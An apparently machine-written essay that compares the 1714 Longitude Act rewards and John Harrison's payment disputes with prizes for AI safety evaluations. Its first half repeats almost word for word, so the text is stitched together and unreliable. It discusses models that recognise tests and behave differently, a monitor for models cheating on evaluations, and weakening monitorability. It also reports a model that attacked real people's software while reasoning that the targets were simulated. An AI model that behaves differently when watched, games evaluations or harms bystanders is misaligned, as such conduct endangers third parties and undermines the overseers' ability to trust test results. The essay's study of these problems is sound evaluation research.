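# The Longitude Act rewards as a model for AI evaluation prizes, and the Board of Longitude's payment disputes

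## Measuring longitude at sea and measuring the safety of AI systems

In 1714 the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea, with larger rewards for more accurate methods. It also named officials and scholars to judge the claims as Commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude. The clockmaker John Harrison worked on the problem for decades, and his fourth marine timekeeper, a watch now called H4, met the strictest accuracy limit on a trial voyage. He and the Commissioners then argued for eight years over how much they owed him.

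Such a promise is an inducement prize, money offered in advance to whoever first meets a stated goal. In the past few years, several funders have offered prizes for methods of testing AI systems. Such a test is a measuring instrument, as Harrison's watch was, and the funders have to find out whether its readings are right before they can declare a winner. The longitude case is useful to study here because Harrison and the Board disputed the payment even though his watch had done well in its trial.

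### Longitude as a difference in time

Longitude is distance east or west of some chosen place. Latitude, the distance north or south, is fairly easy to find from the height of the Sun at noon. Longitude is harder to find because the Earth's rotation carries all places at the same latitude under the same sky once a day, and they differ only in when this happens.

The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. Harrison used this fact to explain the method to lay readers in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, his 1767 defence of his watch. Noon comes four minutes later for each degree a ship sails west, and four minutes sooner for each degree east. A navigator therefore needs to know the local time and, at the same moment, the time at the port the ship left. Harrison thought anyone could get the local time from a few minutes' sight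 of the Sun, provided it stood at least ten degrees above the horizon and noon was at least an hour away. The time at the port has to come from a timekeeper on board. If the local time is ten in the morning when the timekeeper shows twenty past one in the afternoon at Portsmouth, the difference is 200 minutes and the ship is 50 degrees west of Portsmouth.

The same arithmetic converts a limit on longitude into a limit on a clock's error. Parliament's tightest limit was half a degree, which is about 30 nautical miles at the equator, or two minutes of time. The usual reckoning for a voyage to the West Indies was six weeks, so the clock's error had to average just under 2.9 seconds a day or less.

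A timekeeper could gain or lose more than three seconds a day and still meet this limit, provided it did so steadily. The steady number of seconds a clock gains or loses each day is its rate, and a navigator who knows the rate can correct for it. In Harrison's words, a watch need not match the Earth's rotation so long as it completes its own revolutions "in *some known Time*". By his account, H4 gained 11 minutes 50 seconds during six weeks at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in the summer of 1766, or 16.9 seconds a day. A navigator who ignored that gain would have ended up almost three degrees out, six times the limit, but subtracting 16.9 seconds for each day at sea would have left only the error from the watch's unevenness.

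The error in longitude depends on the gap between the rate the navigator expected and the rate the watch actually kept. If the two differ by an average of *d* seconds a day, the longitude is wrong by *d* × *t* / 240 degrees after *t* days, since 240 seconds of time correspond to one degree. A fair trial requires the claimant to declare the expected rate before the ship sails. If someone calculates it afterwards from the same six weeks, the watch will appear to have finished the period exactly right however badly it ran, because the calculated rate already includes the error.

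### What it takes to judge a method

A navigator uses a watch to find the ship's longitude, but someone testing the watch must already know the longitude independently of it. This known value is the reference answer. For a sea trial, it came from astronomy on land, where an observer with a steady instrument and enough time could determine a port's longitude. Harrison recalled that after H4 had gone to Jamaica and back, the remaining task was to compute from observations made at Portsmouth and Jamaica whether the watch had kept the longitude. A trial that ended in mid-ocean would have left no way to check the watch's reading.

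Reference answers can also be wrong, and someone has to maintain them. Harrison complained about this at Greenwich. The Commissioners had put his watch in a box with two locks and given the keys to different people, but the clock that the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, compared it with "was left entirely in Mr. Maskelyne's Power". Tampering with the clock would have looked exactly like a fault in the watch. Harrison had money at stake, and his hints about Maskelyne's honesty deserve considerable caution. Even without them, it remains true that when two timekeepers disagree, a third source is needed to tell which one is wrong.

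Maskelyne was one of the Commissioners. Parliament had promised the money, and the body it appointed arranged the trials, had charge of the reference at Greenwich and ruled on the outcome. Having those who promise a reward also decide whether someone has earned it is perhaps not a very pressing problem when the instrument is familiar, since any competent outsider can check the ruling. It becomes serious when few people understand the instrument and the judges are still working out what a good result would look like.

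### AI safety evaluations are still unfamiliar instruments

An AI safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system can or would do harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation more generally as assessing a system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" in an early post about its testing work.

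Tests of what a system *can* do are the easier kind. A tester can hide a string of text behind a security flaw and see whether the system retrieves it. Nobody will dispute whether the string is correct, though people may disagree about what the success means. Gekker and colleagues consider a test of whether a model can discover new flaws in software. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may remember it, and if it wasn't, the model may still find it described on the internet. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but real attackers have the internet, so the test no longer resembles the danger that prompted it.

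A capability test can also be too easy to show the limit of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews developers' claims about them, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, but it relied on the trend from earlier models and some information from Anthropic to reach that judgment.

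Checking a test for errors also requires reference answers, which are sometimes available. In one study of models that cheat during evaluations, UK AISI built an automated monitor to detect the cheating. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, UK AISI ran it on examples that staff had identified by hand. This is the same procedure as checking a watch against a port of known longitude. The check is limited by the examples, which would not include any kind of cheating that staff had failed to notice, and UK AISI treated its counts as lower bounds.

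Tests of what an AI system *would* do face a problem that no clockmaker had, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), reviews Anthropic's figures for its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. UK AISI used a looser criterion, which was whether the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that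 a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases.

Neither percentage measures how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, which is cheema's main complaint. If awareness made a model behave better in tests by a steady and known amount, testers could subtract it, as a navigator subtracts a clock's rate of 16.9 seconds a day. Anthropic published little or nothing from which to estimate that amount. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company had listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

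In an accident during a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing involved is real. That seems right to me for bad results, but it doesn't establish whether good results can be trusted.

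## Measuring longitude at sea and measuring the safety of AI systems

In 1714 the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude at sea, with larger rewards for more accurate methods. It also named officials and scholars as Commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the claims. The clockmaker John Harrison worked on the problem for decades, and his fourth marine timekeeper, a watch now called H4, met the strictest accuracy limit on a trial voyage. He and the Commissioners then argued for eight years over how much they owed him.

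A promise of this kind is an inducement prize, meaning money offered in advance to whoever first meets a stated goal. In the past few years, several funders have offered prizes for methods of testing AI systems. Such a test is a measuring instrument, as Harrison's watch was, and the funders must check whether its readings are right before they can declare a winner. The longitude case is worth studying because the payment dispute arose even though Harrison's watch did well in its trial.

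### Longitude as a difference in time

Longitude is distance east or west of some chosen place. Latitude, the distance north or south, is fairly easy to find from the height of the Sun at noon. Longitude is harder because the Earth's rotation carries every place on the same parallel under the same sky once a day, only at different times.

The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. Harrison started from this fact when he explained the method to lay readers in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, a sixpenny defence of his watch from 1767. Noon comes four minutes later for each degree a ship sails west, and four minutes sooner for each degree east. A navigator therefore needs to know the local time and, at the same moment, the time at the port the ship left. Harrison thought the local time was easy to get from a few minutes' sight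 of the Sun, provided it stood at least ten degrees above the horizon and noon was at least an hour away. The time at the port has to come from a timekeeper on board. If the local time is ten in the morning and the timekeeper shows twenty past one in the afternoon at Portsmouth, the difference is 200 minutes and the ship is 50 degrees west of Portsmouth.

The tightest limit that Parliament set on longitude error was half a degree, about 30 nautical miles at the equator. Half a degree of longitude corresponds to two minutes of time, so a clock used to find longitude could be wrong by no more than two minutes at the end of the voyage. A voyage to the West Indies was usually reckoned at six weeks, which allowed the clock an average error of just under 2.9 seconds a day.

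The timekeeper could gain or lose more than three seconds a day, provided it did so steadily. The number of seconds a clock steadily gains or loses each day is its rate, and a navigator who knows the rate can correct for it. In Harrison's words, a watch need not match the Earth's rotation so long as it completes its own revolutions "in *some known Time*". By Harrison's account, H4 gained 11 minutes 50 seconds during six weeks at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in the summer of 1766, or 16.9 seconds a day. Ignoring that gain would have put a navigator almost three degrees out, six times the limit, but subtracting 16.9 seconds for each day at sea would have left only the error from the watch's unevenness.

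The longitude error depends on the gap between the rate the navigator expected the watch to keep and the rate it actually kept. If the two differ by an average of *d* seconds a day, then after *t* days the longitude is wrong by *d* × *t* / 240 degrees, since 240 seconds make a degree. For a fair trial, the claimant has to declare the expected rate before the ship sails. If it is calculated afterwards from the same six weeks, the watch will appear to have finished the period exactly right no matter how badly it ran, because the calculated rate already includes the error.

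### What it takes to judge a method

A navigator uses a watch to find the ship's longitude, but someone judging the watch must already know the longitude from another source. This independently known value is the reference answer. In a sea trial it came from astronomy on land, where an observer with a steady instrument and enough time could determine a port's longitude. The watch's reading could not have been checked this way if the trial had ended in mid-ocean. Harrison recalled that after H4 had gone to Jamaica and back, it remained to compute from observations made at Portsmouth and Jamaica whether the watch had kept the longitude.

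Reference answers can contain errors, and someone has to look after them. Harrison complained about this in the Greenwich test of his watch. The Commissioners had put the watch in a box with two locks and given the keys to different people, but the clock against which the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, compared it "was left entirely in Mr. Maskelyne's Power". Tampering with the clock would have looked exactly like a fault in the watch. Harrison had money at stake, so his hints about Maskelyne's honesty deserve a good deal of caution. Even if Maskelyne was honest, comparing two timekeepers shows only how much they differ, and a third source is needed to tell which one is wrong.

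Maskelyne was one of the Commissioners. Parliament had promised the money, and the body it appointed arranged the trials, had charge of the reference at Greenwich and ruled on the outcome. Letting those who promise a reward also decide whether someone has earned it is perhaps not a pressing concern with a familiar instrument, since any competent outsider can check the ruling. It becomes a serious concern when few people understand the instrument and the judges are still working out what a good result would look like.

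### AI safety evaluations are still unfamiliar instruments

An AI safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system can or would do harm. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe evaluation more generally as assessing a system's output in a specific context under specific constraints. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, runs such tests. In an early post about its work, it called model evaluations "a new and rapidly evolving science".

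Tests of what a system *can* do are the easier kind. A tester can hide a string of text behind a security flaw and check whether the system retrieves it. Nobody will dispute whether the string is correct, but people can still dispute what the success means. Gekker and colleagues consider a test of whether a model can discover new flaws in software. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory. If it wasn't but is documented online, the model may look it up. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have the internet, so the test no longer resembles the danger that prompted it.

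A capability test can also be too easy to find the limit of what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews developers' claims about them, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on some information from Anthropic.

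Checking a test for errors also requires reference answers, which are sometimes available. In a study of models that cheat during evaluations, UK AISI built an automated monitor to detect the cheating, then ran it on examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. This is much like checking a watch against a port of known longitude. The check depends on the hand-picked examples, which would not include a kind of cheating that nobody had noticed, and UK AISI treated its counts as lower bounds.

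In tests of what a system *would* do, a model, unlike a clock, may recognise the test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer cheema reviewed Anthropic's figures for its newer model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states had examined each test transcript, and a judge had scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) used a looser criterion. It reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model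 behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

Neither percentage measures how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, and this is a large part of cheema's complaint. If awareness made a model behave better in tests by a steady and known amount, testers could subtract it, as a navigator subtracts a clock's rate of 16.9 seconds a day. By cheema's reading, Anthropic published little or nothing that would let testers estimate that amount. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

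In an accident during a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software by targeting real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. That rule is sensible for bad results, but good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic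 disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

Testers know about evaluation awareness partly because models write out their reasoning, but that evidence is becoming less reliable. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

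Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. A safety test that can't detect high risk is much like a watch that shows noon wherever the ship is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. A reassuring result then multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 80/95, or about 0.84, so it gives little reason to change one's mind.

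METR had met the same difficulty in March with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic, according to METR (2026), was over how sensitive the alignment tests were, given that evaluation awareness might weaken them. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers based part of their confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. Public use provides a kind of reference answer, but only after release, and it provides little evidence about rare or slow harms.

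### Where the comparison is weak

Every point at sea has one true longitude, so navigators with good methods will converge on it, and their errors can be measured in degrees. But there is no agreed scale for the safety of an AI system. Gekker and colleagues advise testers to begin with the decision that the test will inform, then work out who might do what harm, which capability that would take, and at what level the capability becomes dangerous. On that approach, the same model can be safe enough for one decision and not for another. Testing can also affect the result, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, whereas measuring a port's longitude doesn't move the port.

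A deeper objection is that a prize needs a claim definite enough to check, and much of AI safety does not yet have one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current statements about the danger of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outsiders would do better to produce and publish evidence than to audit those statements. She takes part in METR's investigations, so she is in a sense recommending her own work, but the autumn's reviews support her argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on far more access than the October reviewers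 had, yet it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative.

The comparison works better for narrower tests where someone knows the answer, such as whether a model retrieved the hidden string or whether a monitor caught the known cases of cheating. Some recent contests for AI tests rely on judges and others on hidden answers.

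Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be convenient to measure and correspond closely to the danger in question, and experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. They want people to settle the threshold at the design stage rather than argue about it during the assessment. Half a degree of longitude is convenient to measure, and experts can agree on whether a result exceeds it, at least once everyone accepts the reference. It corresponded less clearly to its purpose, and much of the Commissioners' quarrel with Harrison concerned whether one watch's success on a voyage amounted to a method that other ships could use.

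## The 1714 Act: what was promised, for what proof, and who decided

Much of the dispute between Harrison and the Commissioners arose from the wording of the 1714 Act. Parliament promised money for a method of finding longitude, but the trial it required was a voyage to the West Indies, which tests one instrument in the care of one crew.

### How Parliament came to offer a reward

Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, credits the Act largely to a campaign begun in 1713 by William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, who had their own scheme to promote, based on signals to ships. Gould (1923), in *The Marine Chronometer*, describes how they arranged a petition from captains and merchants, which reached Parliament on 25 March 1714. A committee then consulted Isaac Newton, Edmond Halley and others. Newton told the committee that several methods were sound in theory but hard to carry out.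 One was an accurate watch, but he said "such a Watch hath not yet been made" because of the ship's motion, heat and cold, damp, and the change of gravity with latitude. He was no more hopeful about observing the Moon or the satellites of Jupiter. He thought Whiston and Ditton's scheme would help a ship keep track of its longitude but not recover it once lost.

Parliament made much the same judgment in the Act's preamble, which describes the known methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice", according to the extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers*. Nobody had a working method, so it made sense to open the reward to anyone and leave the method unspecified.

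Spain had already tried paying inventors before they proved anything. In 1598 Philip III offered a perpetual pension of 6,000 ducats, a life pension of 2,000 and a gratuity of 1,000. According to Gould, Philip's officials also paid claimants who were still developing their schemes, and asked few questions about whether the schemes could work. In 1610 alone, Luis de Fonseca received 1,900 ducats for work on a compass without magnetic variation, and Gould could not see how such a compass would have helped. The British Act was stricter, since it capped the money for experiments and made the main rewards depend on the Commissioners' judgment and a sea voyage.

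### Three tiers of accuracy

Parliament set three prize tiers, each tied to a stated accuracy. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* prints the clause, under which the first discoverer of "a proper Method" would be "Entitled to" £10,000 if the method gave the longitude "to One Degree of a great Circle, or Sixty Geographical Miles". The reward rose to £15,000 for accuracy within two thirds of that distance and £20,000 for accuracy within half of it. The discoverer's heirs, or anyone assigned the claim, could also collect the money. The clock errors in this table assume a six-week voyage that ends near the equator.

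| Reward | Largest error in position | Largest clock error on arrival | Average clock error per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 miles | 4 min | 5.7 s |
| £15,000 | 40 miles | 2 min 40 s | 3.8 s |
| £20,000 | 30 miles | 2 min | 2.9 s |

A great circle is a circle around the globe that shares the Earth's centre, such as the equator. One degree of it is the same distance everywhere, whereas a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles. Read literally, the clause limited the error in miles, so a clock could be further out at high latitudes. Thirty miles east or west corresponds to 2 minutes of time at the equator and 3 minutes 7 seconds at 50 degrees north, off the English coast. The difference was small for a trial that ended in the West Indies, since the figure at Jamaica's latitude, about 18 degrees north, is 2 minutes 6 seconds.

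### What a claimant had to prove

If five or more Commissioners thought a claimant's proposal promising, Baker explains, they could direct the Navy to pay up to £2,000 in total for trials. After the trials, the Commissioners or "the major part of them" had to determine whether the method was "Practicable, and to what Degree of Exactness".

The reward had two halves, each with its own condition. The first half was due when a majority of the Commissioners agreed that the method would protect ships within 80 miles of the shore, where the danger was greatest. The second was due when a ship using the method had sailed from Britain to a port in the West Indies without exceeding the error limit. The Commissioners chose the port, according to a passage of the Act quoted in the blog Adam Smith, Esq. (2013).

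The Commissioners could also award a smaller sum for a method that missed all three tiers if they found it "of considerable Use to the Publick".

Of all these terms, only the error limit was measured. The Commissioners had to judge whether a proposal was promising, whether it made coasts safer, and whether a failed method was useful enough to deserve a smaller reward. On the plainest reading, a watch that kept longitude to within 30 miles on a voyage to the West Indies would earn £10,000 for that result, but the other £10,000 would still depend on whether a majority of the Commissioners thought it useful near shore.

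The broadest of the opinion terms was the requirement that a solution be "practicable and useful at sea", a phrase that Cambridge Digital Library's *Acts of Parliament and awards* quotes from the Act. It could mean that the method had worked aboard a ship, in which case a successful voyage settled nearly everything. It could also mean that ordinary navigators could use the method and that workshops could supply it at a price shipowners would pay, and a voyage left most of the important questions about that open. The first meaning fits the word "Entitled" and the choice of a voyage as the test. The second fits the preamble's purposes, which included the safety of ships and the trade of Great Britain, because a single accurate watch can guide only one ship at a time. Baker also finds the Act's aims and requirements potentially in conflict.

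### What the Act left out

Neither Baker nor Gould mentions a clause fixing how many voyages a method had to pass or who would compute the result. Neither mentions a duty to explain the invention, a requirement of replication (someone else making or running the method and getting the same result), or a right of appeal.

The number of trials matters because an erratic watch can pass one trial by luck. A watch whose error after six weeks varies around zero with a standard deviation of four minutes is too erratic for the top tier, but if its errors follow a normal distribution, it will still be within two minutes of the correct time on about 38% of voyages. Requiring two independent successes would cut its chance of passing to about 15%. The Commissioners therefore had good reason to want a second trial, though a claimant who had passed the first could just as reasonably call the second a new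 condition.

A fairly modest error in the port's accepted longitude, which was used in the computation, could also move a claimant from one tier to another, because the tiers were only 10 or 20 miles apart.

Officials and scholars came to treat secrecy in ways that a claimant could not have learned from the Act. In January 1737 the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, considered a proposal from John Philip Baratier. Its *Copy of a minute on John Philip Baratier's proposal* records that nothing could be done for him if he kept it secret. Gould found that the Board later gave generous help to promising schemes but refused it to inventors who had taken out patents. Parliament did not legislate about disclosing Harrison's invention until the 1760s.

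### Who judged and who paid

Baker counts 24 Commissioners, although Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* gives 22. Some sat by name and others because of an office they held. Gould's list of offices includes these naval and political figures:

- the Lord High Admiral or First Lord of the Admiralty, the First Commissioner of the Navy, and the admirals of the Red, White and Blue squadrons;
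- the Speaker of the House of Commons and the First Commissioner of Trade;
- the Master of Trinity House, a corporation of mariners.

The scholars were the President of the Royal Society, the Astronomer Royal, and the Savilian, Lucasian and Plumian professors at Oxford and Cambridge. A reward required the agreement of "the major part of them", which meant 13 of the 24 if the phrase referred to the whole body, but could mean only a handful if it referred to those who attended.

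The astronomers had the clearest interest in one kind of method. The Royal Observatory at Greenwich dates from 1675, and under his warrant the Astronomer Royal had to improve the tables of the heavens so that sailors could find their longitude. This tied the post to the lunar-distance method, in which a navigator measures the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star and compares it with printed tables. In the 1750s James Bradley, then Astronomer Royal, commissioned a copy of an instrument designed by the astronomer Tobias Mayer. Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?* reports Bradley's conclusion that Mayer's tables and a good instrument of this kind could give a ship's longitude to within one degree. That was accurate enough for the lowest tier, and Bradley was one of the people who would rule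 on the method.

This doesn't show that Bradley was biased. Few people in Britain were competent to check lunar tables, and most of them had presumably spent years on astronomy, so excluding everyone with an interest would have excluded many of the experts. Similarly, Newton had already told Parliament that nobody had made a good enough watch when he became a Commissioner as President of the Royal Society. An undated note among the papers of Lord Barrington, a politician who dealt with the Board in the 1760s, states that Board members could not receive rewards for their own discoveries. Such a rule removes the financial motive, but a judge may still be attached to a favourite method.

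The Commissioners had no money of their own. They decided what a claimant should get and then had to apply to the Navy for it, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Letter from the Longitude Commissioners to the Navy Board* explains. The British state both paid and judged, but the individual judges did not keep whatever they refused to award. Judging and paying were not fully separate, because some of those who ran the Navy also sat as Commissioners. Until 1763 the Commissioners had no budget even for expenses, and the professors paid for their own travel and board. That year the Crown allowed the professors £15 each per meeting and provided £40 a year for a secretary.

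### How the Act worked until 1760

Gould described the Commissioners as a permanent body set up by the Act. More recently, Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) have argued in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* that Parliament never intended to create a standing board with regular meetings. In their view, Parliament nominated people it thought fit to judge ideas and left the arrangement open to revision.

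The early record fits this view. Parliament gave the Commissioners neither an institutional identity nor resources, and newspapers did not treat them as a standing body. Some Commissioners said they thought it neither possible nor desirable to consider every proposal. But at least one claimant, William Hobbs, seems to have expected a tribunal. He printed a proposal for a spring-driven timekeeper on 12 July 1714, three days after the Act became law. In *A New Discovery for Finding the Longitude*, he addressed those whom Parliament had appointed for "Hearing and Determining Proposals". Most claimants went instead to the authorities they already knew, chiefly the Astronomer Royal, the Royal Society and the Admiralty. These authorities arranged some sea trials, but without money approved by the Commissioners.

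Historians have not confirmed any joint meeting of the Commissioners before 1737. Clerks compiled and recopied the surviving minutes later, often from one participant's notes. Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* warns that they contain errors and do not cover every meeting. In 1763 the Commissioners reported that their papers were "in great Disorder and Confusion".

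Harrison's work finally brought the Commissioners together. He had taken his first sea clock, now called H1, on a voyage to Lisbon, probably in 1736. History Today's *Longitude* dates the voyage to 1737, but it also places the Commissioners' first meeting, which took place on 30 June 1737, nearly a year after the voyage. According to documents that History Today describes, H1 reached Lisbon with an error far greater than the prize rules would have allowed. Nobody reported this at the time, and historians had assumed that the clock kept good time. If the error came from an unsteady rate, it would probably have been even larger after six weeks at sea on the much longer voyage to the West Indies.

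At the 1737 meeting, Harrison obtained £250 towards an improved clock. He did not ask for the West Indies trial. The £250 was a progress payment, meaning money for further work before a claimant has met the prize goal. The Commissioners may have granted it without knowing how badly H1 had performed on the way to Lisbon.

Royal Museums Greenwich's *Memorandum to explain the accounts of the money raised* lists two further payments of £500 to Harrison, one in March 1741 (possibly 1742 by modern reckoning, since the English legal year then began on 25 March) and one on 23 July 1746. The money came from the sale of old naval stores. The memorandum describes the payments as "for a machine for the discovery of the Longitude", but the £2,000 in the Act was for trials, so the Commissioners seem to have stretched that clause to cover construction. Whiston, who had helped start the campaign for the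 Act, also received £500 in 1741, for instruments.

These four payments total £1,750. If they all counted against the £2,000, the Commissioners had only £250 left after 1746. Parliament then passed an amending Act, probably in 1753, to make the provision for experiments "more effectual" and to add Commissioners. Harrison's payments between 1741 and 1755 reached £2,000, and he received a further £500 in 1760. Cambridge Digital Library's *Extracts from Board of Longitude minutes* notes that Maskelyne later copied the £500 from the minutes as £250, so the records are inconsistent even on that figure.

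By the end of 1760, Harrison had received about £2,750, more than a quarter of the lowest reward. He had built three large clocks and the watch H4, and none of them had yet made the voyage to the West Indies that the Act required.

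## The trials of Harrison's watch on voyages to Jamaica and Barbados, 1761 to 1765

In March 1761 Harrison told the Commissioners that H4 kept time as well as his third sea clock, H3, and much better than he had expected. He asked for a sea trial of both. Gould records that the Commissioners agreed at once and gave him £250 to fit out his son William, who would make the voyage because Harrison was 67.

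### The voyage to Jamaica

The trial started late because the Navy had sent the intended ship elsewhere. When the Navy found a substitute, HMS Deptford, in October, Harrison decided to rest his claim on H4 alone. The delay also weakened the trial's design. The organisers had planned to determine Jamaica's longitude afresh from the moons of Jupiter. Everyone who can see one of these moons pass into the planet's shadow sees it at the same instant, so two distant observers can calculate the difference in longitude between them from their local times. Because it was so late in the season, the organisers settled for the longitude that astronomers already accepted.

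The watch travelled in a case with four locks. William Harrison had one key, and the other three went to Captain Dudley Digges, his first lieutenant, and the Governor of Jamaica, who was a passenger on the ship. All four men were supposed to be present whenever anyone opened the case, even for winding. They did not follow the rule strictly, but the three officials later certified that William never had access to the watch without at least one of them present.

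Observers found local time at both ends of the voyage by the method of equal altitudes. An observer notes the watch's reading when the Sun reaches a certain height in the morning, and again when it comes down to the same height in the afternoon. Noon is halfway between the two readings, after small corrections. The observer doesn't need to know what the height is. According to *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*, a chapter of a 1966 biography of Harrison, a Mr Robertson set the watch at Portsmouth on 7 November 1761.

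The Deptford sailed on 18 November. On the ninth day out of sight of land, the crew's estimate from speed and course put the ship at 13°50′ west of Greenwich, while H4 put it at 15°19′, about 75 miles further west. Digges offered to bet five to one that the watch was wrong. William persuaded him to hold his course, and at six the next morning they sighted Porto Santo, an island near Madeira, as William had predicted. Digges later asked to buy the first timekeeper Harrison put on sale.

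The ship reached Port Royal on 19 January 1762, according to a re-examination of the trial in the magazine Ocean Navigator. A few days later William Harrison and an astronomer, John Robison, took equal altitudes there to find the local time. About 81 days had passed since Robertson set the watch.

At Portsmouth the watch had lost 24 seconds in the nine days between two sets of equal-altitude observations, or 2⅔ seconds a day. At that rate it would lose 216 seconds in 81 days. After allowing for this loss, the watch was 5.1 seconds slow at Port Royal, so it must have been about 221 seconds slow before the correction. An error of 5.1 seconds of time is about 1.3 minutes of arc, or 1.2 nautical miles at Jamaica's latitude. The limit for the full £20,000 was 30 miles.

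The 1966 biography gives the corresponding limit on the watch's error as 1 minute 54 seconds. This figure seems to come from shortening two minutes to allow for Jamaica's latitude, but because the limit was stated in miles, the time should be lengthened, to 2 minutes 6 seconds. The watch's corrected error was tiny compared with either figure.

### Why the Commissioners ordered a second voyage

The Commissioners met on 17 August 1762 and refused to certify that Harrison had met the terms of the Act. The minute, which Cambridge Digital Library reproduces, records their opinion that the experiments "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea". They ordered a further trial of the watch and Harrison's clock in the West Indies. They also granted him £2,500, to be deducted from any later reward, because the watch was "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public". This wording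 is close to the clause of the 1714 Act that allowed a smaller reward for a useful method that fell short of all three reward tiers.

Gould gives two technical reasons for the refusal: nobody knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough, and the method used to find the watch's rate at Portsmouth was unreliable.

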